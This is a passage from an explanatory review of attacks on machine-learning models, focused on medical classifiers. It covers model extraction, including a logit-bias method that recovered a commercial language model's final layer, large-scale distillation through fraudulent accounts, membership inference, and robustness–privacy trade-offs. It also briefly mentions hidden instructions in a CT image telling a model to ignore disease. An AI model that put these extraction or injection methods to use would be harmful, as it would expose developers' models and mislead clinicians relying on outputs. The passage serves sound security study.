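| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Personal income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
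| BigML | Decision tree | Credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, so an attacker can't recover it by solving an equation. But everyone who reaches the same endpoint in the tree gets the same confidence score, which identifies that endpoint. If the score is 83.7% for patients aged up to 64 and jumps to 91.2% at 65, the tree contains a question about whether the patient is at least 65. The attacker changes one input at a time until they have found all the questions.

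Small neural networks took more queries to copy. For networks with 20 hidden units, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 5,400 queries on average to build a copy that agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time. When the confidence scores were hidden and only labels were returned, the researchers could still copy several types of model almost perfectly, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

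Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, studied networks whose units output zero until their input passes a threshold. They recovered the first layer of networks with two, three or four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. According to Carlini and colleagues, such methods don't carry over to large language models because those models are far bigger, contain other kinds of components, and take words as input, which an attacker can't adjust by tiny amounts.

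### One layer of a commercial language model

Carlini and colleagues started from the other end of the model. Before choosing the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. It calculates these scores from a much shorter list of numbers:

$$z = W g$$

Here g is the short list, z is the list of scores, and W, the final layer, is a table of parameters. The length of g is the model's width, and models with more parameters tend to be wider.

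A toy model with five tokens and a width of two answers with a list of five scores, and every such list is a mixture of the same two underlying lists. Once an attacker has two answers that aren't multiples of each other, they can write any third as a combination of those two, which reveals that the width is two. With the open model Pythia, the number of independent answers stopped growing at about 2,048, which is its width.

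The same answers reveal W, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. Nobody could determine that mixing from the answers alone, because mixing the columns and changing g to match would produce identical scores.

Commercial services did not show customers the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for the five likeliest tokens, and let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The attacker could add a large bias B to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five beside the usual favourite, R. The score of each boosted token i, relative to R, was then

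$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

where y is the reported log-probability. Working through a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens in fours takes about 25,000 queries for each prompt, but the queries were short and cheap. The researchers tried the attack on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
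| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. But the final layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, it holds about 131 million parameters, or roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the next one. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists other isolated parts that researchers have stolen, including the decoding algorithm, which chooses the next token from the scores.

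OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One option is to stop customers from using biases and log-probabilities in the same query, since combining them makes the attack about 10 times cheaper. Removing log-probabilities altogether doesn't block the attack, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model starts to choose it, and the bias needed reveals the token's score. The best attack of this kind took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for the method above.

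Information can also leak through the computer that runs a model, for example in how long it takes to answer or how much power it draws. A reviewer who only reads the model's answers would miss these leaks. Carlini and colleagues leave timing out of their threat model, but cite an earlier attack in which someone using the same server as a model could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers.

### Inferring the design

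*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) tested how much a model's answers reveal about its architecture and training. The researchers trained thousands of small classifiers of handwritten digits, varying 12 settings such as the number of layers, the training algorithm and the amount of training data. They then sent 100 images to each of 5,000 classifiers and trained a second model to predict the settings from the answers. The table shows the second model's average accuracy on 1,000 classifiers it hadn't seen.

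| What the attacker sees for each image | Settings predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 34.9% |
| Most likely digit | 39.5% |
| Least likely digit | 54.4% |
| All ten digits, ranked | 69.7% |
| Probability of every digit | 73.4% |
| Probability of every digit, for specially designed images | 80.1% |

The most likely digit reveals little because good classifiers nearly always agree on it. They differ much more in which digit they rate least likely. From the full probabilities for ordinary images, the attack also identified whether the developers had trained the model on the whole dataset, a particular half or a particular quarter. It was right 90% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

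An attacker's practice models may not resemble the real one. When Oh and colleagues attacked classifiers with more layers than any in the practice set, or with different training settings, the best method kept between 70% and 92% of its advantage over guessing. They also attacked 19 public classifiers of ordinary photographs from five architecture families. With 100 queries, they identified the family 90.4% of the time.

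### Copying on an industrial scale

An attacker who can't solve for a model's parameters can train a new model to reproduce its answers. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes an early attack in which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues targeted remotely hosted neural networks without knowing their internals or training data. Oh and colleagues explain that the purpose was to build adversarial examples on the copy.

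Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Since 2025, US companies have complained that competitors are distilling their models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would give a new model worked examples to learn from.

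According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. A cap on each customer's queries, like the one on the ICO's checklist, would therefore do little to stop an attacker with thousands of accounts. Anthropic says it recognises these campaigns by patterns such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

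A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that some developers buy transcripts from resellers, who often save their customers' conversations without telling them. A doctor who used Claude through such a reseller could expose a patient's details even if the model leaked nothing.

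Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and the public can't check the account data behind them. Fortune (2026) places the accusations in a long-running debate about the line between fraud and normal industry practice. The numbers measure how much the copiers collected, which is good evidence that people try to copy valuable models but weak evidence of how closely the copies match Claude.

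Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new defences have cut the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) links the drop to limits on access to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic calls the evidence early, and copiers have adapted to its previous defences.

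### Does a copy make other attacks easier?

Copying a model exposes trade secrets, and it can also help an attacker make the original model give wrong answers. Someone with a copy of our X-ray classifier could run PGD on it as often as they liked without the hospital noticing, then upload only the finished image.

In *Machine learning security and privacy* (2024), Paracha, Arshad and colleagues call knowledge of a model's architecture crucial to building attacks. Oh and colleagues used their 19 photograph classifiers to measure how much this knowledge helps.

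| What the attacker knows about the target | Images misclassified |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so builds the attack on several families | 82.2% |
| The family, inferred from the target's answers | 85.7% |
| The true family | 86.2% |
| The exact model | 100% |

Inferring the model's family raised the misclassification rate by only 3.5 percentage points, because an attack built on a mixture of public models already worked well. Compared with using the mixture, knowing the family raised the rate by 12 points for ResNet models but lowered it by 6 for SqueezeNet, perhaps because there was only one other SqueezeNet model to build the attack on. The tests used 100 images, and the classifiers got roughly 30% of them wrong even without an attack.

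Attacks were much more effective with the exact model. In the medical tests by Finlayson and colleagues, white-box PGD left the melanoma classifier with no correct answers, but PGD built on a separately trained model of the same design was less effective. An exact copy would have made the attack as effective as the white-box one. However, the attacks that recover exact parameters work on simple models or small networks, not on a deep image classifier.

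With a deep classifier, an attacker could copy only its behaviour, and the copy might be no better than a public X-ray model. They could instead query the hospital's classifier directly while altering the image. Copying makes more sense for an attacker who wants to alter many images or expects the hospital to notice repeated queries about the same one.

The same trade-off applies to privacy attacks. Tramèr and colleagues considered a face-recognition model trained on 40 people. Reconstructing one face by querying the model directly takes about 20,600 queries. They instead used 41,216 queries to make a close copy of the model, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy. Copying takes about twice as many queries as reconstructing one face directly, but it saves queries if the attacker wants three or more faces. For all 40, it took about a twentieth as many.

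Some models contain training records, so copying the model also copies those records. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with kernel logistic regression, which compares each new input with stored training examples. They built a model around 20 handwritten digits, used its answers to solve for its parameters, and recovered recognisable images of individual digits. No major service offered this type of model at the time, but a hospital that built one from patient records could expose those records in the same way.

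An attacker could also use a copy as a reference model for membership inference if they trained it without the target patient's X-ray. But a public model may work too, as it did when Knolle and colleagues attacked two chest X-ray classifiers.

The link between copying a model and later attacks is therefore strong when the attacker can recover exact parameters, or when the parameters include patients' records. It is weaker for a typical medical image classifier with public substitutes. Resistance to copying also does not imply privacy. *Holistic Risk Assessment of Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Yang, 2022) found that among 12 image models, those that were harder to steal tended to be more exposed to membership inference.

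### Should the design be secret?

Developers of leading language models publish little about their design. Carlini and colleagues note that developers usually cite competition and the safety risk of giving attackers more information. The results of Oh and colleagues give some support to the safety argument, though more for withholding parameters than for withholding architecture. An attacker could infer the architecture family from 100 queries but gained little by knowing it, while an attacker with the exact parameters succeeded every time. Parameters also help with some privacy attacks, such as the attribute inference that Jayaraman and Evans tested with an attacker who had few similar records.

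Publishing the architecture lets other scientists reproduce a result, look for flaws and compare designs. It also discourages developers from relying on defences that work only while nobody understands them. Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. For a model, this means assuming that the attacker knows the architecture, the training method and any defences.

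The owner of a stolen model can replace it, as with a stolen cryptographic key, but unlike an old key, the old parameters still carry information about the patients whose data trained them. Keeping parameters private is therefore reasonable even when the design is public.

Carlini and colleagues also defend publishing attacks. The flaw they found existed whether or not they reported it, and another team discovered it at about the same time. But before publishing, they warned the companies they knew to be vulnerable. They also deleted the parameters they had recovered and withheld the widths of two models at OpenAI's request.

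Some defences against copying a model depend on secrecy and could harm ordinary users. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers. They also warn that copiers already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. If a hospital's system mistook a doctor for a copier, it could give the doctor a deliberately distorted risk score. Openly blocking the suspicious account would be safer, because a doctor locked out by mistake would at least know to get the answer another way.

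## How likely is it that someone would carry out these attacks?

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, usually on models they had trained, downloaded or received permission to test. The main exception is the copying of commercial language models, which Anthropic and US agencies say happens on a large scale. There is much less evidence of real attacks on medical models, and some privacy researchers think membership inference is barely a threat outside the laboratory.

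### Reported incidents

Public reports of attacks on AI systems of any kind are scarce. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues add in *When Your AI Becomes a Target* that these reports omit crucial facts about the company and its system, so nobody can properly investigate the attackers' motives.

AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evasion attack on a chest X-ray model at an NHS trust, but the evidence is too weak for this to count as a documented case. The attacker reportedly broke into the software that passes images from the hospital's archive to the model. Over about six weeks, the attacker reportedly added the same faint pattern to 340–400 images, changing no pixel by more than 4/255. Such an attack is technically plausible, but the trust is unnamed, and no regulator or news outlet appears to have confirmed the story. The details also fit together badly, because the attacker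 supposedly wanted confident "healthy" scores for diseased lungs, yet the supplier supposedly noticed too many scores in the middle of the range.

Other detailed accounts are openly hypothetical. Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, sets out eight ways to poison medical models and calls them "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". In one, people book ordinary-looking appointments and recite scripted histories, so that an AI note-taking tool fills the hospital's records with false data. Karolinska Institutet (2026) also says this is not known to have happened.

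Conventional attacks on hospitals are well documented. In 2024, criminals used ransomware (software that locks up a victim's files until they pay) against Synnovis, which runs pathology services for the NHS. The attack cost the NHS around £30 million, according to the University of East Anglia's *How chaos theory could turn every NHS scan into its own fortress*. Healthcare Management's *Trust reveals thousands of records were stolen during cyber attack* reports that the attackers stole over 2,000 patient records from one trust alone. ICT&health's *What did the NHS learn after a cyberattack killed a patient?* (2026) says the disruption contributed to a death at King's College Hospital in London. At a 2026 radiology congress, experts discussed hidden instructions in a CT image that told a model to ignore any disease. But the disruption Behrends describes in *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt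 injection*, which left a county's health service working on paper for months, began with a phishing email.

### What practitioners have met and feared

Surveys of people who build or run AI systems are a few years old or come from companies that sell security products. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners in industry and found some evidence that attackers had got around AI systems in practice. The practitioners worried about unreliable decisions, leaks of business information and bias. Their answers partly reflect prior knowledge, since those who already knew about machine-learning security judged the threats differently from those who didn't.

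A later survey of 271 practitioners, *Towards More Practical Threat Models* (2023), compared how companies used AI with researchers' assumptions about attackers. It covered six attacks, including evasion, model stealing and membership inference. All six could apply to real systems, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that an outsider would rarely have.

Security companies report much higher numbers. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* cites a study by one of them, HiddenLayer, which found that 77% of companies had identified AI-related breaches. It also reports that two in five organisations had experienced an AI privacy breach or security incident, but that only a quarter of these were malicious attacks. Since the figures mix accidents with attacks, they can't show how often anyone has tried evasion or membership inference. *Healthcare faces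 growing AI medical device security risks* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers a vendor's survey of more than 550 healthcare decision-makers. It points to a gap between how fast hospitals adopt AI devices and how well they can secure them, which is a reason for concern but doesn't show how often attacks happen.

### Why attack the model at all?

An attacker usually needs the patient's record to carry out membership inference, and so may already know the diagnosis. A thief who breaks into the hospital's systems gets names, results and images together, and can copy unencrypted scans within minutes, according to the University of East Anglia. Membership inference gives only a probability, for one person at a time. A criminal who wants thousands of records to sell or hold to ransom would do better to steal the database.

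Membership inference better suits a person or company that has a legitimate account, is interested in one individual and doesn't want to break in. An insurer, employer or relative may hold part of that individual's record, and Knolle and colleagues found that part of a record was enough to expose some patients. Outsiders can also collect a lot of personal detail. In *Anonymization*, Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) describe how Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in a medical insurance dataset without names in 1997 by matching his date of birth, sex and postal code to the public voter register. This was an attack on records rather than a model, and it worked because details other than his name could identify him.

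The objection is weaker when the record doesn't itself reveal the diagnosis, as with the routine blood tests mentioned earlier, which an insurer may have. An employer is unlikely to have someone's chest X-ray, but may well know their age, sex and symptoms.

### The sceptics' five conditions

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) makes the fullest case against worrying about these attacks. It lists five conditions that an attack on a predictive model would have to meet to be a real threat, and checks whether 13 well-known attacks meet them. The papers that introduced those attacks reported 61 tests, each of one attack on one dataset.

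| Condition | How the review judges it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Membership discloses something sensitive | The attacker can infer a confidential detail with certainty | Not possible, because no dataset covered its whole population |
| The model is not overfitted | Accuracy is at most 10 points higher on training data than on new data | 10 of the 37 tests with enough information |
| The model is good enough to deploy | Accuracy is within 5% of the best published | 12 of the 50 tests with enough information |
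| The attack is reliable | At least 95% of positive results are right when 10% of candidates are members | 16 of 61 tests |
| The attack is affordable | It needs few extra models, little computation and few queries | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met all of the last four conditions at once. The strongest ones, LiRA and RMIA, were usually reliable, but researchers had mostly tested them on overfitted or uncompetitive models.

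The first condition rests on what Jebreel and colleagues call a membership paradox. If the training data covers only part of a population, a record that matches the target might belong to someone else, so the target can plausibly deny any inference drawn from it. If the data covers everyone, membership is already known. This is a good argument when the attacker is trying to fill in a missing detail about the target, but it doesn't work for a model trained only on people with one disease. Membership in a dataset of cancer patients reveals that someone had cancer, even if the dataset doesn't include every cancer patient in the country. Jebreel and colleagues accept that revealing membership in a sensitive group can violate privacy.

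Attackers can also meet the computing requirements more easily than before. The review rates RMIA as computationally demanding, but Knolle and colleagues ran it on two public X-ray classifiers without training any models.

The other conditions are harder to dismiss. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, retested LiRA on models trained as a careful developer would train them. They altered the training images in more varied ways, used other standard measures against overfitting, and built some models from one already trained on a large public set of photographs. These are the CIFAR-10 results for an attacker with 256 shadow models.

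| How the model was trained | Accuracy on new images | Members caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA tests | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| With more measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| With those measures and a pretrained model | 97.0% | 0.5% |

Better training made the models more accurate and harder to attack. The researchers then made the attacker choose a cut-off without seeing how the target model scored its own training data, as a real attacker would have to. With the second kind of model, the attacker aimed for one false accusation per 100,000 non-members but averaged 33. The set of images that LiRA flagged changed a lot when the researchers repeated the training, though the ranking of images by exposure was more stable.

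The retest used no medical data, and it reported averages. The clinical audit by Knolle and colleagues also guarded against overfitting, but still found a few highly exposed patients. Good training therefore protects most people, but a hospital can't assume it protects everyone.

### How often would an accusation be right?

Even an attack with very few false positives can make mostly false accusations if members are rare among the people the attacker checks. The share of positive results that are right, called the precision, is

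$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \mathrm{TPR}}{p \times \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p) \times \mathrm{FPR}}$$

where p is the share of candidates who are members, TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR is the false-positive rate. Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and an insurer runs it on 100,000 people.

| Share who are members | Members caught | Non-members wrongly accused | Positive results that are right |
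|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| 10% | 500 | 90 | 85% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 50 | 98% |

Laboratory tests usually make half the candidates members, which makes the attacks look more precise than they would with fewer members. In the retest of LiRA, precision for the second kind of model averaged 91% when 10% of candidates were members and 67% when 1% were. For the pretrained models, it was 71% at 10%. Rezaei and Liu had argued earlier, in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), that false alarms make the attacks impractical because most people an attacker checks are not members.

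Whether 34% is reassuring depends on what the attacker wants to do. It is far too low to justify accusing anyone, but it is 34 times the starting probability of 1%, which an insurer deciding whom to investigate might find useful. Jebreel and Sánchez accept that such results can provide leads. A person wrongly flagged could also suffer, even though their data was never used to train the model.

This attacker learns almost nothing from a negative result, because the attack misses 95% of members. If 1% of candidates are members, a candidate the attack doesn't flag still has a 0.95% chance of being one.

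The calculation also changes from patient to patient. In the earlier invented example, the detection rate was 28% for the unusual patient and 0.15% for the typical one, at a 0.1% false-positive rate. If each had a 1% chance of being a member beforehand, a positive result would be right about 74% of the time for the unusual patient and 1.5% for the typical one. The base rate therefore protects typical patients much better than unusual ones.

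### Flawed tests on language models

Some early results on language models overstated the threat because the tests were badly designed. A fair test compares members and non-members that differ only in whether the model was trained on them. Since developers often keep their training data secret, researchers picked the two groups by date. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, counts Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 as members and those about events from after 2023 as non-members. An attack can do well on this test by separating old articles from new ones, even if it can't tell whether the model was trained on them.

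Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how serious the problem was by writing "blind" attacks that never query a model. On WikiMIA, the best published attack caught 43.2% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. Looking for dates in the text caught 52.3%, and a classifier based on word choice caught 94.7%. Blind attacks beat the best published results on all eight datasets tested.

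*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) found the same flaw in a different way. It ran an attack on two groups of Wikipedia articles that the model had not trained on, and the attack still told the older group from the newer one. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) also reports that attacks score much higher when the two groups being compared differ in date. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) points out that a newer version of WikiMIA probably has the same problem, because it only moves the dates forward.

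Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, used a cleaner way to choose the groups. The developers of Pythia, a family of open language models, shuffled the training text and saved copies of each model partway through training. For each saved copy, text already used in training counts as member text, and text due to be used later counts as non-member text. Because of the shuffling, the groups don't differ in date or topic. On these groups, six published attacks had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

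Attacks that use more computation do better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran LiRA on language models with up to a billion parameters, which required training many reference models on billions of words. The attack worked, but its AUC was below 0.7 in practical settings.

These findings are a good reason to distrust many claims about chatbots, but they don't apply to the patient-level audit of medical models. That audit took its members and non-members from random halves of the same dataset, so an attacker couldn't use dates or topics to tell them apart. However, the separate attack on two public X-ray classifiers did compare data from different hospitals.

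### Suspicion and proof

Suppose a patient believes that a company trained a model on their record without permission. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that membership inference could not prove this in court. The patient would have to show that the attack has a low false-positive rate, meaning it would be unlikely to give a positive result if the company had left the record out. To measure that rate, someone would have to train models in the same way without the record. An outsider doesn't know what else was in the training data and usually couldn't afford to train a large model.

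Researchers have tried to get around this by testing the attack on other data, but every substitute has problems. Newer documents differ in date from the training data. Unpublished drafts of a document seem better, but publishing the final version can change the rest of the training data. For example, Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because it had trained on reviews and fan pages.

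Similar records can also mislead attackers. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that attacks often mistake close neighbours of training records for members of the training set. In a hospital, the neighbour might be another X-ray of the same patient, so the attacker would still have found the right person, but it might also belong to someone else with similar lungs, and then the attacker would have the wrong one.

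Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of sound evidence that a model was trained on someone's data. One is a canary, such as a random number that the owner adds to a document before publishing it. If the owner picked the number at random from 1,000 options and the model scores it as more familiar than all the others, the chance of this happening by luck is at most 1 in 1,000. The owner could also watermark the text by subtly favouring certain words, or get the model to reproduce a long passage exactly.

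The argument is sound for outsiders examining a secret model, but it exempts laboratory tests where the researchers control the training data. A hospital auditing its own model has that control, since it can train versions with and without a given patient's data. The argument also doesn't rule out an insurer acting on a guess, because the insurer can quietly raise a premium without having to convince a judge. The difficulty of proof may hurt patients more than it protects them, by making it hard to show that a company misused their data.

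### What the shortage of incidents can tell a reviewer

Membership inference leaves the classifier working normally, and Knolle and colleagues note that one query from an apparently ordinary user can be enough. The hospital sees a normal request, and the patient may never learn why an insurer turned them down. Few reports would reach the public even if such attacks were common, so the shortage of reports is only weak evidence that they are rare, and it is no evidence that they are common.

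Evasion should be easier to notice than a privacy attack, because a doctor may disagree with the model and the altered image may still be on file. Even so, good evidence of evasion in hospitals is hard to find. A reviewer who drops privacy tests because nobody has documented an attack would have to drop robustness tests for the same reason. There may be other reasons to put robustness first, such as the physical harm a missed diagnosis can do, but they concern an attack's severity rather than its likelihood.

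The past is also a poor guide to the risk from a model that people can download. A hospital can limit an interface or shut it down, but it can't recall copies of the parameters, and attacks improve. When Carlini and colleagues introduced LiRA in 2021, it was ten times more powerful than earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. Two years later, RMIA greatly reduced the computation such attacks need. Training methods have improved too, but they can't protect patients whose data was used to train a model already released.

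### Which deployments are most at risk?

Gadotti and colleagues describe a long dispute between "formalists", who want privacy protection that holds in almost any setting, and "pragmatists", who take into account who will receive the data and which contracts and access controls apply. Data protection law is partly pragmatic because it asks which means of attack someone is reasonably likely to use. The setting also matters for membership inference against a classifier.

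| Training data | Who can use the model | Risk from membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with one disease | Anyone can download it | Highest: membership reveals the diagnosis, and the hospital can't withdraw the model |
| Patients with one disease | Approved users, through an interface | Substantial: one query may be enough, but the hospital can check users and close accounts |
| General population | Anyone can download it | Usually low today, but future attacks will apply to the same parameters |
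| General population | Approved users, through an interface | Lowest |

The middle two rows could switch places, because a general hospital's data may include a small group whose presence is revealing, such as patients from a psychiatric ward. The table also doesn't cover generative models or attribute inference, which can work on people who were never in the training data. A language model trained on ordinary clinical notes belongs near the top, even if its patients come from the general population, because it may reproduce what the notes say. Some of the copied text will be harmless template wording, though.

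The models most likely to face evasion attacks may differ from those most likely to face privacy attacks, because the training population hardly affects the likelihood of evasion. Access does matter, since anyone who downloads the parameters can prepare a white-box attack in private. The attacker must also be able to alter an image before the model reads it and have something to gain from a wrong answer. A classifier that helps decide insurance claims from images uploaded by claimants is therefore a more likely target than one that reads scans straight from the hospital's own machine, with a radiologist checking each result. If the insurance classifier was trained on the general population and the hospital classifier on HIV patients, the insurance classifier needs the more demanding robustness test, while the hospital classifier needs the more demanding privacy test.

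## Does strengthening a model against one kind of attack weaken it against the other?

When a hospital strengthens its classifier against one kind of attack, it can make the other kind easier. Adversarial training, the best-established defence against altered inputs, often makes a model leak more about its training data. Some defences against privacy attacks work by making a model easier to fool. Neither effect is universal, and most of the evidence comes from ordinary photographs, not medical records.

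### Adversarial training and membership inference

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six robustness defences on photographs of faces, clothes and everyday objects. Three of the defences train on altered images, and the other three aim for provable robustness. All six made membership inference easier. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for the first three, using the better of two membership attacks.

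| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered new images | Accuracy under attack, training images | Accuracy under attack, new images | Membership guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| PGD-based | 87.3% | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |
| Distributional | 90.1% | 40.6% | 25.9% | 67.2% |
| Difference-based | 88.0% | 76.1% | 46.5% | 67.1% |

PGD-based training raised the attack's margin over random guessing, which is right 50% of the time, from about 7 percentage points to 26. On the face photographs, the margin grew as much as 4.5-fold.

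Ordinary training fits the model to each training image. Adversarial training also fits it to the allowed alterations of that image, so each image influences the model's answers on a range of similar inputs. Developers want those answers to stay stable when any X-ray a doctor might upload is altered, but they can only train on altered versions of the X-rays they have. That is why the PGD-trained model withstood attack on 96% of its training images but only 47% of new ones.

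The gap gives an attacker a new way to test for membership. They can run PGD on a person's image, and if the model is still confident in the right answer, the image was probably in the training data. On the face photographs, this attack was right 68.8% of the time against the PGD-trained model, compared with 61.7% for an attack that used only the unaltered image. It was close to guessing against the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, which failed on altered images whether they came from the training data or were new.

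These are average success rates, and the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best result. The averages don't show how many people an attacker could identify with few false positives.

More robust models don't always leak more. The difference-based method trains a model to give similar answers to an image and its altered version. In the table, models trained this way were as robust on new images as those trained with the PGD-based method but leaked much less. On the faces and clothes, they were more robust and leaked less. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) compared several kinds of adversarial training on three datasets and also found that the more robust models did not necessarily leak more. However, allowing larger changes during training could expose images that a model would otherwise barely memorise.

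*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) proves that, for a simple kind of data, adversarial training can raise or lower the risk of membership inference, depending on the size of the allowed input changes and the number of training records. A developer who uses adversarial training should therefore expect leakage to change, but must measure it to know by how much and, in some cases, in which direction.

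### Why robust models can give up clearer pictures

Adversarial training also makes model inversion easier. In this attack, the attacker searches for an input that the model confidently assigns to a category. Shokri and colleagues got only blurs when they tried it on CIFAR-10. In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) showed with three attacks that inversion becomes feasible on CIFAR-10 models after adversarial training.

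An ordinary model labels many meaningless patterns "bird" with high confidence, so the attacker's search usually ends at one of them. Adversarial training teaches the model to ignore many of these patterns, so the search has to produce something that looks more like a bird to get a high-confidence label.

Several defences against inversion are supposed to work by reducing how much information about the training images a model holds. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) tested this explanation in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, using face-recognition models in which each category is one person. They deleted over 97% of the pixels from every training image, trained a model on what was left and then attacked it. A separate classifier recognised the right person in 59% of the reconstructions, compared with 63% for an undefended model of similar accuracy trained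 on complete images.

The attack evidently works even if the model hasn't seen complete pictures. Torp and colleagues argue that its success depends on the kind of pattern the model relies on. An attacker can reconstruct much more of a face from a model that recognises people by the shape of their eyes and nose than from one that relies on nonrobust features, which are useful for classification but invisible to people.

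### Predicting leakage from robustness

If that is right, defences that prevent reconstruction should make models easier to fool. Torp and colleagues tested this with three defences. MID and BiDO penalise the model during training for depending too much on details of its inputs. TL-DMI starts from a public model and trains only some of its layers on the private images. The table shows results for one set of models, trained on photographs of celebrities.

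| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Reconstructions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 84.7% | 78.0% |
| MID | 95.0% | 77.0% | 39.1% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

The attacks on accuracy used extremely small changes. Every model scored 0% at the usual bound of about 8/255, so the researchers used three smaller bounds. Even the largest, 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1, is less than one brightness level on the 0–255 scale, too small for an ordinary image file to store. The scores are therefore better evidence about which patterns a model uses than about how accurate it would be under a realistic attack.

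Across 18 models, a formula based on clean accuracy and accuracy under attack predicted leakage closely, with a fit of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Clean accuracy added almost nothing once the formula included accuracy under attack. Cutting the share of recognised reconstructions by 1 percentage point was associated with a loss of 0.3 to 5.4 points of accuracy under attack, depending on the bound. The upper figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 58.3. The close fit could be partly due to chance, because the formula has four inputs and was fitted to only 18 models, but the result held up in 56 versions of the analysis.

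This correlation can't show that lower robustness causes better privacy, so the researchers ran an experiment. They trained ten face-recognition models and randomly chose five to receive "anti-adversarial training". This method alters a photograph of one person until the model misidentifies it as another, then trains the model to label the altered photograph as the second person. The model learns to rely on the invisible alteration more than the visible face. The share of reconstructions that were recognised fell from 84% to 6.5%.

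*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* reports that a model trained this way correctly classified 94.1% of unaltered photographs, but only 11.9% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.00001.

### Attacks that adapt to the privacy defence

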